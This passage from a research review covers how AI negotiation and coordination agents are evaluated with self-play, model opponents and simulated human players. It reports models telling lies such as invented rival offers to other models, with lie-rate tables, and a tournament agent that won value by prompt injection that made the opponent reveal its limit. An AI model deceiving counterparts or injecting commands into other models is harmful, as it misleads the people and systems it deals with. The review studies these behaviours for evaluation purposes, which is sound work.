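and the second player's is the reverse. When λ is 0, each player cares only about their own items, which the researchers call semi-competitive. When λ is 1 both receive the total, so the game is cooperative, and when λ is −1 it is strictly competitive. The rules stay the same while the players' interests change.

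The researchers trained GPT-3.5, now a very old model, for ten rounds. In each round, two copies of the model played 500 games, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the dialogues that scored above average. Sixty crowd workers, who earned $0.20 per point, then played 1,175 games with models from different rounds. In the table, a deal is Pareto-optimal if no other division would help one player without hurting the other.

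| Game and measure | Self-play, before | Self-play, after | People, before | People, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Semi-competitive: score** | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| **Semi-competitive: deals** | 6.8% | 96.4% | 13.3% | 76.5% |
| **Semi-competitive: Pareto-optimal** | 2.2% | 46.0% | 8.9% | 49.0% |
| **Cooperative: score** | 0.7 | 12.1 | 4.6 | 11.6 |
| **Cooperative: deals** | 6.8% | 91.0% | 32.7% | 64.0% |
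| **Cooperative: Pareto-optimal** | 5.8% | 89.6% | 16.3% | 38.0% |

Training improved every measure with both copies and people, so the results with copies correctly indicated the direction of change with people. In the cooperative version, the proxy gap in the tenth round was probably at least two points, though the scores given after training, 12.1 with copies and 11.6 with people, differ by only half a point. The 11.6 is the highest score with people in any round, and the score had started to fall by the tenth round, when 64% of games ended in a deal. Even perfect play averages only 15 points a game, so a model that reaches a deal in 64% of games can hardly average more than 9.6.

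Before training, self-play instead underestimated the score with people. In the cooperative game, the untrained model scored 0.7 with its copy and 4.6 with people, who helped it by suggesting which items to claim. Self-play sets an upper limit on the score with people in a cooperative game only if the copies are close to equilibrium, and these copies were far from it, reaching a deal in 7% of games. People had less reason to help in the semi-competitive version, and the untrained model scored only 0.8 with them.

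Self-play also gave a false picture of what the model had learned. In the semi-competitive game, the correlation between training round and score in self-play was 0.44 over all games and 0.34 over games that ended in a deal. With people, it was 0.29 over all games and −0.04 over games that ended in a deal. The trained model reached more deals with people, but the deals were no better. Liao and colleagues conclude that it had learned to follow the rules and stop inventing items rather than to negotiate.

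Cooperative dialogues between copies became much longer during training, as the copies shared all their point values. Unlike the copies, people sometimes skipped parts of long messages and then submitted claims that did not match, which accounts for some of the failed deals.

A second experiment shows the risk of using self-play to decide when to stop training. The researchers fine-tuned the model on semi-competitive games that GPT-4 had played, then continued training it through self-play. Between the second and third rounds, the self-play score fell from 5.8 to 5.6, while the score with people fell from 5.8 to 3.6.

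### Dividing a fixed sum

Self-play scores are even less informative when the players only divide a fixed sum. In the strictly competitive version of Deal or No Deal, the average self-play score is always zero, so Liao and colleagues had the model from each training round play 100 games against GPT-4. Training had made copies of the model better at reaching deals with each other, but the model did not improve against GPT-4. In preliminary tests, even the best models regularly failed to reach deals with people.

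The same problem affects haggling over a price. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) ran 100 self-play negotiations over a house sale with each of four small OpenAI models. The seller would accept $225,000 or more, and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. In earlier experiments, pairs of people had settled at a median of $230,000, the midpoint. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini settled at a median of $225,000, o4-mini at $226,300 and GPT-4.1-nano at $228,500.

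A price of $225,000 gives the buyer the whole gain and the seller none. Because the same model plays both sides, its average gain over the two roles is $5,000 at any price in the range. The model could be a strong buyer, a weak seller or both, and the evaluator has to test each role against the same outside opponent to find out which.

The prices also depended on details that should not have mattered. When the prompt gave the buyer a strong position, two copies of o4-mini settled at $225,000 without a description of the house and at $235,000, the most the buyer could pay, with one. Shah and colleagues also conclude that better models do not negotiate better, but they tested only four small models, which is too few to support that.

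Results with a stronger model point the other way. For *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) adapted exercises from business school negotiation courses and collected more than 25,000 negotiations among 13 models and 167 sessions involving people. They define the gain from a deal as how much better off the two sides are in total than if they had walked away. In one exercise, *Main Street*, students who had just finished a negotiation course sold a property to GPT-5. Across 68 deals, GPT-5 took 60.3% of a $200,000 gain and the students 39.7%.

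Those shares exclude the roughly 8% of sessions that ended without a deal. Counting these as zero reduces GPT-5's average to roughly 56% of the available gain, which is still a clear win over trained people in a pure price negotiation. GPT-5 did similarly well against the other 12 models, averaging 63.1% in a different price exercise, compared with 58.1% against students when it used the same basic prompt. The similarity may be partly luck, since GPT-5 always played the buyer with students but took both roles with models.

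### The top-ranked model against students

The gap was wider when the parties negotiated over more than a price. *Hire Talent* is a job negotiation over seven issues, in which both sides can gain if each gives way on what it cares about less. When every model was given extra steps to privately track the offers and plan its next move, GPT-5 ranked first of the 13. The researchers' ranking formula implies that it would take roughly 60% of the gain against an average rival.

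GPT-5's share against students was 46.2% over 40 deals, with a 95% confidence interval of about 37% to 55.5%. The students and GPT-5 may therefore be equally good, but 60% looks too high for GPT-5's share against them. Part of the difference could come from the coaching the students received on this kind of negotiation immediately beforehand. They also knew they were facing an AI, which can change how people bargain.

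GPT-5 was the only one of the 13 models that negotiated with people, so the human sessions give some evidence of its level but can't show whether the ranking would hold against people. It might not, because the ranking changed a good deal between exercises even when models negotiated with each other. With the basic prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 came first in negotiations with several issues and 11th in the price negotiation.

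The ranking also depended on whether the opponent was a copy. In a job exercise similar to *Hire Talent*, Zhu and colleagues compared how much of the largest possible joint gain each pair achieved. Pairs of students averaged 87%, two copies of GPT-5 96%, and two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 only 80%. Judging Claude Opus 4.5 by these figures alone would underrate it as a negotiator on several issues, because it took the largest share of any model when it faced rivals. Testing the ranking with people would require human sessions for several models, including one from the bottom and one whose rank varies between exercises.

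### Similar gains from different offers

Two groups can also earn the same amount by playing in ways that would not work well together. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people play a trading game in groups of three, then gave the same starting positions to groups of language models and groups of Bayesian agents. Each player starts with ten chips of each colour. Green chips are worth $0.50 to everyone, while the other colours have private values between $0.10 and $1.00. Players take turns offering chips of one colour for chips of another.

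A Bayesian agent keeps a list of the values the other players might have and makes the offer with the highest expected gain for itself. After each answer, it rules out the values that don't fit. It assumes that the others will accept any trade that leaves them better off.

| Group | Share of the largest possible gain | Typical offer |
|---|---|---|
| **People** | 59% | About as many chips offered as requested |
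| **GPT-4o** | 62% | Often more chips offered than requested |
| **Bayesian agents** | 74% to 80% | Fewer chips offered than requested |

The figures for people and GPT-4o come from the version with three colours, and the Bayesian range covers all versions. GPT-4o looks like a good substitute for a person on gains, but its offers were very different. It gave away up to five chips for one and proposed many trades that would have left it worse off, and the other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted. People made more balanced offers and were refused more often. Both models in the study date from 2024, so current models may not make such generous offers.

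The groups never mixed, so the 80% was also measured against copies. Suppose a player who values blue chips at $0.80 offers two green chips for five blue ones, and the other player values blue at $0.15. The proposer would gain $3.00 and the other player $0.25. A Bayesian agent would accept, because it takes any gain. A person who sees only a request for five chips in exchange for two might well refuse, and a Bayesian agent making that offer would then earn nothing from it.

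GPT-4o's habits could fail in the opposite way, because people who notice that it accepts almost anything might ask for more, which would reduce its gains. Qian and colleagues raise this possibility, but their design can't test it. An evaluator could test it by reusing the existing starting positions, replacing one person in each human group with GPT-4o, and comparing its gain and offers with those of the person it replaced.

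### Lies told to other models

An evaluator may care more about whether a system lies than about how much it earns. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5 read each transcript alongside both sides' private instructions and count the false factual claims, such as an invented rival offer. Its counts correlated at 0.755 with those of two human readers on 96 transcripts, which makes GPT-5 a useful but imperfect judge. The table shows lies per hundred messages in negotiations between models given only the basic prompt.

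| Model | All exercises | Several issues | Price only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 39.9 | 47.9 | 24.0 |
| **GPT-5.2** | 33.9 | 33.2 | 35.4 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 31.7 | 23.3 | 50.4 |
| **Grok 3** | 16.1 | 7.9 | 35.4 |
| **Grok 4** | 11.3 | 6.7 | 20.6 |

Gemini 3 Pro told the most lies of the 13 models in negotiations over several issues, but only three models told fewer in the price negotiation. Zhu and colleagues describe the Grok family as among the least deceptive. That description fits Grok 4 in both kinds of exercise, but Grok 3 told more than four times as many lies when only the price was at stake. A model's overall lie rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of exercises, even when the opponents are always models.

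The paper gives no lie rates for the sessions with people. These could differ from the rates among models, because people may ask for proof, or may share less information and leave more room for bluffing. Lying seems to have helped slightly among models, but a person who catches a lie may break off the talks. In the models' negotiations over several issues, a side whose lie rate exceeded its opponent's by one standard deviation took about 1.9 percentage points more of the gain.

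Liao and colleagues' study of Deal or No Deal has the same limitation, because it counted faulty messages only in games between copies of the model, not in games with people. They had GPT-4 flag messages that misstated the sender's values, proposed an impossible division or contradicted an agreement. In the semi-competitive game, the share of flagged messages fell from 27% to 6% over training, which suggests that the model became more honest, or at least more accurate, with its copies.

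This gap would be fairly easy to close for PieArena, which already has 144 sessions between students and GPT-5. Running the same judge on those transcripts would show whether GPT-5 lies to people as often as it lies to models. The check would cover only one model, but a difference would be a strong reason to doubt that the other 12 models' rates apply to people.

### A design change with opposite effects

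Evaluators often use simulations to choose between two versions of a system, which requires only that the direction of the effect also hold for real people. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (Cohen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,000 conversations between simulated people and AI agents with conversations between 290 real people and the same agents. Two of the five scenarios were job negotiations. In the other three, the agent had a reason to hide something, such as the fact that a product it was selling was unsuitable.

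The researchers changed one feature of the agent at a time, including its warmth, expertise and transparency. A transparent agent sometimes showed its private reasoning to the other person. The researchers also gave the simulated people different personalities and measured the real people's personalities with a questionnaire.

In the simulated job negotiations, personality mattered most, and agreeable candidates earned fewer points. With real people, the agent's features mattered more, especially transparency. Cohen and colleagues suggest that simulations may model personality fairly well but miss how strongly people react to an agent's observable features. It is hard to judge from these data whether the simulations modeled personality accurately, because only 25 of the 290 participants scored low on agreeableness and the study could easily have missed a real effect.

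The results for transparency are more informative, because the researchers assigned that feature at random. In simulations of the sales scenario, transparency lowered both the agent's truthfulness, as rated by a language model, and how much the participants learned. With real people, it raised both, so relying on the simulation would have given a false reason to switch the feature off.

The model that rated the conversations scored the transparent sales agent as more truthful, but the real customers rated it as less truthful, perhaps because they could now see that it had something to hide. Whether transparency "improves honesty" thus depends on who does the rating, so the evaluator should choose the raters before collecting any data.

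These reversals justify caution but are not settled findings. Each scenario had 58 people and five versions of the agent, so only about 12 people per scenario would have met the version without transparency. The method also estimates the strength of each effect without testing whether it could be due to chance. An evaluator who plans to choose a design by simulation should repeat at least the most important comparison with far more than 12 people per version.

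### Tactics that work on models

A tournament between models can reward tactics that work only against models. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents then negotiated with each other about 120,000 times, over a chair's price, a lease and a job offer.

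The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection, sending text that the opposing model treated as a command. The opponent then revealed the limit of its bargaining position, and the agent pressed for terms close to it. A person has no reason to obey such a message and might find it odd enough to end the talks. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that such tactics may not work on people.

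Using many opponents did not prevent this. The agents had 253 sets of instructions, but they all ran on GPT-4o-mini, so a weakness in that model was a weakness in nearly every opponent. Evaluators can reduce the problem by using opponents built on several models. They should also read the highest-scoring transcripts and ask whether the decisive message would have worked on a person.

The competition's broader scoring did penalise the tactic, because it counted how the other side felt about the negotiation as well as the value claimed, and the injecting agent's ratings were in the bottom 4% of the field. The agent with the best combined result prepared thoroughly before each negotiation and protected its plans from opponents. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations, ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed, and made some of the best impressions on opponents in the competition.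 Careful preparation does not depend on the opponent being a model, so this result is more likely than the injection result to transfer to human opponents.

Agents with friendlier instructions reached more deals but earned fewer points in the deals they reached. To see whether people would respond in the same way, Vaccaro and colleagues had 259 people negotiate with the agents and rate the experience. People's ratings correlated with the models' ratings at 0.54. The researchers take this as a sign that the findings generalise to people, but the correlation accounts for only about 29% of the variation, and it concerns impressions rather than deals or points.

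The researchers do not yet have enough data to rank the agents by their results against people. They estimate that a reliable ranking needs at least 100 human negotiations per agent, or about 25,000 for all the agents. They had 1,550, around six per agent. That would have been enough to rank 15 agents, so an evaluator with a limited budget for human sessions should use the model tournament to pick a short list and test only those agents with people.

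## Building and checking stand-ins for human players

A program that acts like a person could take part in enough negotiations to rank every agent in that competition, at only the cost of computing, but the ranking would be only as good as the program's imitation of people. Evaluators can train such a stand-in on recordings of human play or, if they have none, instruct a language model to act as a person.

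### Imitation, and a penalty for leaving it

The simplest kind of imitation, behavioural cloning, treats play as a prediction problem. At each decision in a recorded game, a neural network receives everything the player knew, *h*, and gives every legal action a probability. Training lowers

$$L_{\text{BC}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi(a_i \mid h_i)$$

where *N* is the number of recorded decisions and *a* is what the person did. A network that gave the person's action a probability of 90% adds 0.11 to the sum, and one that gave it 10% adds 2.3.

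A model trained to imitate human players can predict single moves well and still play badly. One odd move takes it into a situation that its training games don't cover, where its next move is more likely to be odd too. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, trained models to imitate people playing three-player Hanabi. The models scored zero in about 71% of games played with copies of themselves, while the people they imitated averaged 23 points out of 25.

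The usual remedy is to let the imitation improve through reinforcement learning while charging it for abandoning human habits, as Diplodocus did in Diplomacy. Dizdarević and colleagues minimised

$$L(\theta) = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{RL}}(\theta) + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{BC}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

Here θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the stand-in's network, and π with the subscript θ is the policy they produce. The first loss is the ordinary one for reinforcement learning, which falls as the stand-in becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to better scores than expected. The finished imitation, π with the subscript BC, no longer changes. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much likeness counts against score. The last factor measures how far the stand-in has moved from the imitation:

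$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_a \pi_{\text{BC}}(a \mid h)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{BC}}(a \mid h)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid h)}$$

If the imitation gives a hint 80% of the time in some situation and discards a card 20% of the time, a stand-in with the same habits gets no penalty. One that hints half the time gets a penalty of 0.19, and one that hints 99% of the time gets 0.43. The penalty is heavy when a stand-in drops something people sometimes do, but mild when it adds new habits. A stand-in that spends 10% of its moves on an action the imitation never chooses, and splits the rest between hints and discards in the same proportions as the imitation, gets a penalty of only 0.11. The Diplodocus penalty ran in the opposite direction and would have been far larger in that case.

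A penalised program can be stronger than a plain imitation and at least as human-like. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) applied a similar penalty to search. In chess and Go, the resulting programs predicted human moves better than imitation alone and also played better. In no-press Diplomacy, the program predicted human moves as well as imitation did and was much stronger.

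But human weaknesses can disappear during training. *Convex Markov Games* (2024) describes a program for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that began with a penalty for departing from recorded human play, which the researchers then phased out. The final policy earned each player 0.48, close to the human policy's 0.46, but its exploitability was about 0.0001, compared with 0.47 for the human policy. This was a success for the researchers, who wanted an equilibrium. However, the program would be useless as a stand-in for testing whether a system takes advantage of people.

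### The Hanabi proxy agents

Dizdarević and colleagues used an unusually large set of recorded games from the website hanab.live, 101,096 with two players and 46,525 with three. The site's players learn the H-Group conventions, signalling techniques that they mix and adapt as they play. The researchers trained two imitations for each number of players. They measured self-play scores after every pass through the data and kept the highest-scoring version of each imitation. This selection already favours imitations that play well with copies of themselves over those that predict people best. They then refined each one with the combined loss, setting λ between 0.1 and 0.3.

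| Stand-in | Imitation, self-play score | After refinement | Imitation, games scoring zero | After refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two players, first** | 19.6 | 22.6 | 11.4% | 0.1% |
| **Two players, second** | 19.0 | 23.0 | 17.7% | 0.04% |
| **Three players, first** | 5.2 | 20.9 | 75.8% | 0.3% |
| **Three players, second** | 7.3 | 21.2 | 66.0% | 0.2% |

To check that the refined programs still played like people, the researchers first had them play with the original imitations. One three-player imitation averaged 7.2 points with copies of itself and 18.9 with two refined programs. A program refined without the penalty averaged 4.0 with copies of itself and only 6.9 with the same two partners, so the penalty had preserved the conventions.

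The refined programs also predicted moves in human games that no program had trained on. The two-player programs chose the person's actual move 63% of the time, and the three-player ones 44%. The imitations had scored 67% and 51%, so refinement made the programs slightly worse at predicting human moves, although it made them better players.

The refined programs closely matched people on two measures of conduct. In two-player games, people gave a hint on 47% of the turns when they could, and the programs did so on 45% and 48%. The programs also had about as much information as people did about the cards they played. In a move-by-move review of one two-player game, the researchers judged that 88% of the moves followed the conventions.

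None of these tests had a person play with a stand-in. Dizdarević and colleagues call such a test the "ultimate validation" and leave it to future work. The imitations are a weak substitute for a person because the refined programs were developed from them. The prediction test covers only situations that people reached, not those a stand-in creates through its own mistakes. Two players can also hint equally often but mean different things by their hints.

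The researchers host the stand-ins on a server, where a team can register a system and play 1,000 games with them for each number of players. They also released 3,079 of the human games for training. The first two-player results show that predicting people and cooperating with human-like partners are separate skills. The entrant that predicted people best was trained only to imitate the released games, and it had the lowest score, 2.1 points. A program trained to play well with such an imitation scored 19.4, although it was one of the worst predictors. An Off-Belief Learning program that used no human data came first with 21.0.

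Imitation can also preserve common habits and lose rare ones. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, trained an imitation on 1,700 of the released games and measured its convention gap, which is the failure rate predicted from the literal hints minus the actual failure rate. For a common kind of play, made right after a colour hint to the newest card, the imitation's gap was 60 percentage points. People also use colour hints that touch one card to make the partner play a different one. For plays after such hints, the gap was 61 points for people but −6 for the imitation, meaning that it failed more often than predicted. These plays make up only about 1% of the recorded ones, so the imitation saw few examples.

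The partner may explain part of this collapse. The imitation scored zero in every game with its own copy, so Fukushima and Puphal paired it with a program that hardly uses such hints. A person might misread that partner too. In the earlier study of the convention gap, people who played with programs also did worse than the literal prediction on cards that no hint had touched. Pairing people with the same program would show how much of the collapse is due to the partner. Fukushima and Puphal did not test the stand-ins of Dizdarević and colleagues, which learned from many more games. In Fukushima and Puphal's own experiments, extra data made imitations of a program more faithful.

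### Test partners made like the training partners

A stand-in can also overstate how well a system will do with people if the system has practised with similar stand-ins. Suppose a training method produces partners that choose convention A 90% of the time, while people choose it half the time. In the matching game worth 10 points, a system that learned to choose A will average 9 points with new partners from the same method but 5 with people. The evaluator may miss this error because the system has never played with the test partners before.

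*ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) criticizes tests for cooperative programs because many use evaluation partners built by the same method as the training partners. Holding out data helps only partly. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) follows a common practice for *Overcooked*. It trains one imitation on 70% of the recorded human games and another, reserved for evaluation, on the remaining 30%. But both imitations were produced by the same method, so they probably share some of its faults. In one kitchen, the evaluation partner also learned from only three games.

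To build their test partners, Wang, Zhang and colleagues instead give a program extra reward for certain events in the game, so that it develops a preference, and train a second program to be its best possible teammate. They repeat this with many different preferences and select the partners whose best teammates differ most from each other, because two partners that look different may need the same reply. A system's score with a partner is its reward divided by the best teammate's reward, so a system that gets 60 when the best teammate gets 80 scores 0.75.

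They then ranked five training methods using different partners and compared each ranking with the one from games with people. These are the ranks in one of the two kitchens they report. HSP, MEP and COLE train agents with varied partners, as Fictitious Co-Play does.

| Test partners | HSP | MEP | Fictitious Co-Play | COLE | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
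| **Partners with preferences** | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| **Imitation of people** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| **Self-play programs** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Spearman's correlation. With five systems it equals

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{1}{20}\sum_i d_i^2$$

where *d* is the difference between a system's two ranks. It comes to 1.00 for the partners with preferences, 0.60 for the imitation and 0.10 for the self-play programs. Even the 0.60 is generous, because all the partners agree that self-play comes last. Without that easy case, the correlation for the imitation falls to 0.2 and the one for the self-play programs to −0.8. In the other kitchen, the imitation did as well as the partners with preferences, at 0.90.

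Results from only two kitchens and five systems are weak evidence for any one way of building partners, though most studies offer less. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) points out that researchers rarely test whether rankings against synthetic partners predict coordination with people, and proposes a 100-participant study to test this.

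### Prompting a model to act as a person

Prompting requires no training, but most available models have already been through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested how this stage affects a model's resemblance to people. They assembled transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and measured how well open models predicted each response. In almost every comparison, the version without post-training predicted people better. The average difference was small, 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models, but it grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations of the Qwen family.

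Telling a model a participant's age, nationality and education barely changed its predictions of their responses. Fine-tuning on human data worked better. Centaur, a model trained on part of the collection, improved by 0.28 standard deviations on experiments it had not seen. An evaluator with even a modest set of recordings might therefore do better to fine-tune an open model than to write elaborate personas for a closed one.

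A careful prompt can still help in strategic games. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) started with a game in which two players each ask for an amount from 11 to 20, and a player earns a bonus for asking for exactly one less than the other. Someone who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19, someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. They wrote prompts for different depths of this reasoning and found the mixture of prompts that best matched a set of fewer than 200 human choices. They then generated 883,320 new games, drew 1,500 at random, and had 4,500 people play one each.

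On average, the prompted GPT-4o gave the actions people chose 1.54 times as much probability as GPT-4o did without the prompts, and 1.38 times as much as the equilibrium prediction did. The games were randomly sampled from a set of 883,320 that includes both cooperative and zero-sum games, so the result applies to the whole set. It covers only first moves, and the experiment did not test how people respond after an opponent has cheated them.

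Manning and Horton also explain why prompts need testing in a different game. Suppose people who divide $20 give away between $6 and $9. A prompt that tells the model to choose a random number from 6 to 9 will match them and any held-out part of the same data, but it makes no sense in a game with $5 to divide. An instruction to be self-interested but fair could fit the first game equally well and might carry over to the second.

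### Simulated customers against real ones

The customer-service studies also show that the choice of simulator can change a result as much as the choice of population. Seshadri and colleagues, who recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, first had four models play the customer in 115 retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. The agent succeeded in 67.0% of tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. That 9-point difference is about as large as the range among the young adults they recruited, from 41.0% for speakers of African American Vernacular English to 49.2% for speakers of Standard American English, on a smaller set of tasks.

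The American results showed that simulation overstated success on some tasks and understated it on others, depending on how difficult they were. In the other countries, simulation also overstated success on the easiest tasks, though some of that error is probably due to chance in which tasks the researchers picked.

The reasons for failure differed too. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with human customers. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the simulated failures and 24% of the human ones. The most common cause of failure with human customers was the customer's misunderstandings or omissions. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would put too little effort into helping confused customers.

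Zhou, Sun and colleagues compared 31 simulated customers with 451 people on 165 tasks and combined six measures into an index from 0 to 100. Four measures cover conduct, one covers how closely the agent's success rates with simulated customers match its success rates with people at each level of difficulty, and one covers the customer's ratings of the service. Three separate groups of people did every task, so the researchers could also score people against each other.

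| Customer | Communication style | Reaction to errors | Error in success rates, points | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Other people** | 87.4 | 93.5 | 8.1 | 92.7 |
| **DeepSeek-V3.1** | 45.1 | 87.6 | 11.9 | 76.0 |
| **GPT-5.1** | 47.3 | 88.1 | 17.2 | 73.5 |
| **GPT-4o** | 31.5 | 72.4 | 9.6 | 71.2 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 60.8 | 56.3 | 11.7 | 71.1 |

GPT-4o gave success rates almost as close to the human ones as a second group of people did, but its style was the least human of the four models in the table. It was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and expressed uncertainty twice as often as they did. GPT-5.1 reacted to errors much like a person, but its success rates were the furthest from the human ones. Which model looks like the better stand-in therefore depends on whether the check covers only outcomes or only reactions to errors.

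A prompt meant to correct a stand-in's known differences from people can make it less accurate overall, so each newly prompted stand-in needs its own check. Zhou, Sun and colleagues wrote a persona for GPT-5-mini based on their own findings and tested it on 50 tasks. Some habits moved closer to people's, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the error in success rates rose from 18 to 29 points. An instruction to be less polite worked better for Seshadri and colleagues, reducing the error for some of the worst-served groups.

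Both studies used a single agent to compare simulators with people. They measure how far the simulated results are above or below the human ones, so they don't show whether tests with simulated customers would rank several agents correctly.

### Four validation suites and a biased customer

*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether the methods for checking simulated users would notice a bad one. The simulated users worked with agents on websites, games and other products. The researchers introduced ten faults on purpose, such as changing the user's goal, ending sessions early or approving broken work, and applied validation suites adapted from four earlier studies.

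Two suites caught six of the ten faults, one caught five, and one, adapted from the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, caught none. All four missed a simulated user instructed to favour one agent by excusing its errors and accepting imperfect work, even though the favouritism changed the agents' scores and ranks. Such a user can write natural messages and pursue the right goal, so each conversation looks fine by itself, and the bias appears only when evaluators compare how the user treats different agents.

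An unaltered stand-in can be very lenient. In one real session, the original user had asked for a channel name, description, logo and banner. One agent delivered the images and another delivered only instructions for making them with a different tool, but the simulated user called both packages perfect.

Other checks gave the faulty version higher scores. When every simulated user in a group approved broken work, the best measure in one suite, VISTA, scored that group above the sound one in about 99% of comparisons. One fault can also offset another. The normal simulated users talked for longer than people do, so cutting their sessions short made them look more human.

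Zhou, Hsu and colleagues propose their own suite of tests, which checks whether simulated sessions rank agents as real ones do, whether simulated users behave like people on average, and whether each keeps the goals of the person it represents. The suite detected all ten faults, but the same team chose the faults and designed the suite. It also detected favouritism only narrowly. The bias lowered the suite's measure of ranking agreement by 0.04 and the nearest rival's by 0.03, and the rival's drop could have been chance. If only a tenth of the sessions were biased, the new measure could hardly distinguish them from sound ones.

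The team then applied its suite to six stand-ins, using 351 real sessions and nine agents. Here are the scores out of 100 for four of the stand-ins.

| Stand-in | Ranking of agents | Average behaviour | Individual goals and habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SimulatorArena's method** | 57 | 79 | 74 |
| **Claude Sonnet 5 with a user profile** | 47 | 87 | 83 |
| **τ²-bench's method** | 33 | 82 | 74 |
| **MIMESIS-9B** | 27 | 82 | 61 |

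Of the four stand-ins, the one that ranked agents best was the least human in its average behaviour. It scored 0.67 against the reference ranking on Kendall's measure, which is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by all pairs. Nine agents make 36 pairs, so it had 30 right and 6 wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.44, with 26 right and 10 wrong. Stand-ins that can separate strong agents from weak ones may therefore still be unable to tell which of two similar agents is better.

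### From service to strategy

These comparisons involve customers who want help from an agent that is supposed to give it. They have little reason to bluff, retaliate or hide how much a refund is worth to them, so the results can't show whether a prompted stand-in does these things the way people do. The results do suggest a problem to check for, because simulated customers tend to volunteer every detail, and a simulated buyer that did the same would reveal the most it would pay.

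Evidence from bargaining is similar. In the house sale studied by Shah and colleagues, three of the models playing the seller often revealed their lowest acceptable price early, against their instructions. People made concessions in bursts and then held firm, scoring 0.64 to 0.72 on the researchers' index of rigidity. GPT-4.1-mini scored only 0.008 as a buyer, while GPT-4o-mini was slightly more rigid than people, at 0.74 as a seller, so no single correction for agreeableness would suit both models. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, also cite earlier experiments in which language models were more trusting than people in trust games and more cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma.

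A stand-in that trusts too readily could make an exploitative system look more successful than it would be with people. It could also hide a system's willingness to retaliate, because it gives the system nothing to retaliate against. The size of either error is unknown until someone measures it in the game being tested.

### A validation procedure

The evaluator should set aside some human sessions for testing before building the stand-in. Each player's sessions should be kept together, either for building or for testing, because moves from one player's games are too alike to serve as independent tests. The test sessions should include at least one variant of the game not used in training or prompt writing. If the tested systems practised with imitations of people, the stand-in should be built with a different method and, if possible, from different recordings.

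People and the stand-in should then play the same role against the same systems, with identical instructions. Wang, Geng and colleagues compared 2,124 human conversations about planning with 1,856 simulated ones, but the people talked to assistants from several companies, while the simulated users talked only to GPT models. The people also had 79 tasks and the simulated users had 22, so some of the differences in behavior could come from the assistants or the tasks.

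The comparison between a stand-in and human players should cover outcomes and conduct separately, since GPT-4o matched people's gains in the trading game of Qian and colleagues while making far more generous offers than people did. The useful measures of conduct are responses to particular situations, such as how often a player accepts a low offer, defects after a betrayal or walks out after a threat. Comparing two groups of people on the same measures shows how much difference to expect from chance and individual variation, and a stand-in can't reasonably be expected to match people more closely than the two groups match each other.

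The next step is to check whether the stand-in ranks systems in the same order as human players do. The evaluator needs human results for several systems, including a weak one, a strong one and two that are close together, and should report which pairs the stand-in puts in the wrong order. A high correlation that depends on one very weak system, such as the self-play agent in the kitchen game, is little help in choosing between good ones. If the human results can't separate two systems, they neither confirm nor refute the stand-in's order for that pair.

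An evaluator can also test the validation check by planting a fault in the stand-in. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, the evaluator could secretly make the stand-in forgive every defection by one system. If the validation scores hardly change, the check would probably miss an accidental bias of the same kind.

The check has to be repeated when the tested model changes, because the proxy gap depends on both the model and the stand-in. A new model may score higher by using a phrase that the stand-in gives in to, or by holding out for a third offer that it always accepts, without doing any better against people. A small human test of both the old and new models can detect this. If the new model leads by 12 points against the stand-in but by 2 against people, most of the improvement is specific to the stand-in. The same test is needed when the language model behind the stand-in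 is updated, even if the prompt stays the same.

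## Controlling what each side believes about the other

A stand-in that plays exactly as people do can still give a misleading result if the tested system's prompt describes the stand-in as a program, because the system may play differently against a program. People adjust too. Dvorak and colleagues found that participants cooperated less when ChatGPT was making their partner's decisions. An evaluator therefore has to control how the opponent is described in both the system's prompt and the instructions given to human participants. A system's "belief" here means only the expectation about its opponent that its play or written reasoning reveals.

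### One game, three descriptions of the opponent

*LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) tested 28 models on the guessing game in which the number closest to two-thirds of the average wins. One prompt described the other players as humans, another as AI models, and a third as "AI models like you". Each model answered each prompt 50 times. There were no actual opponents, so only the wording could change a model's guesses.

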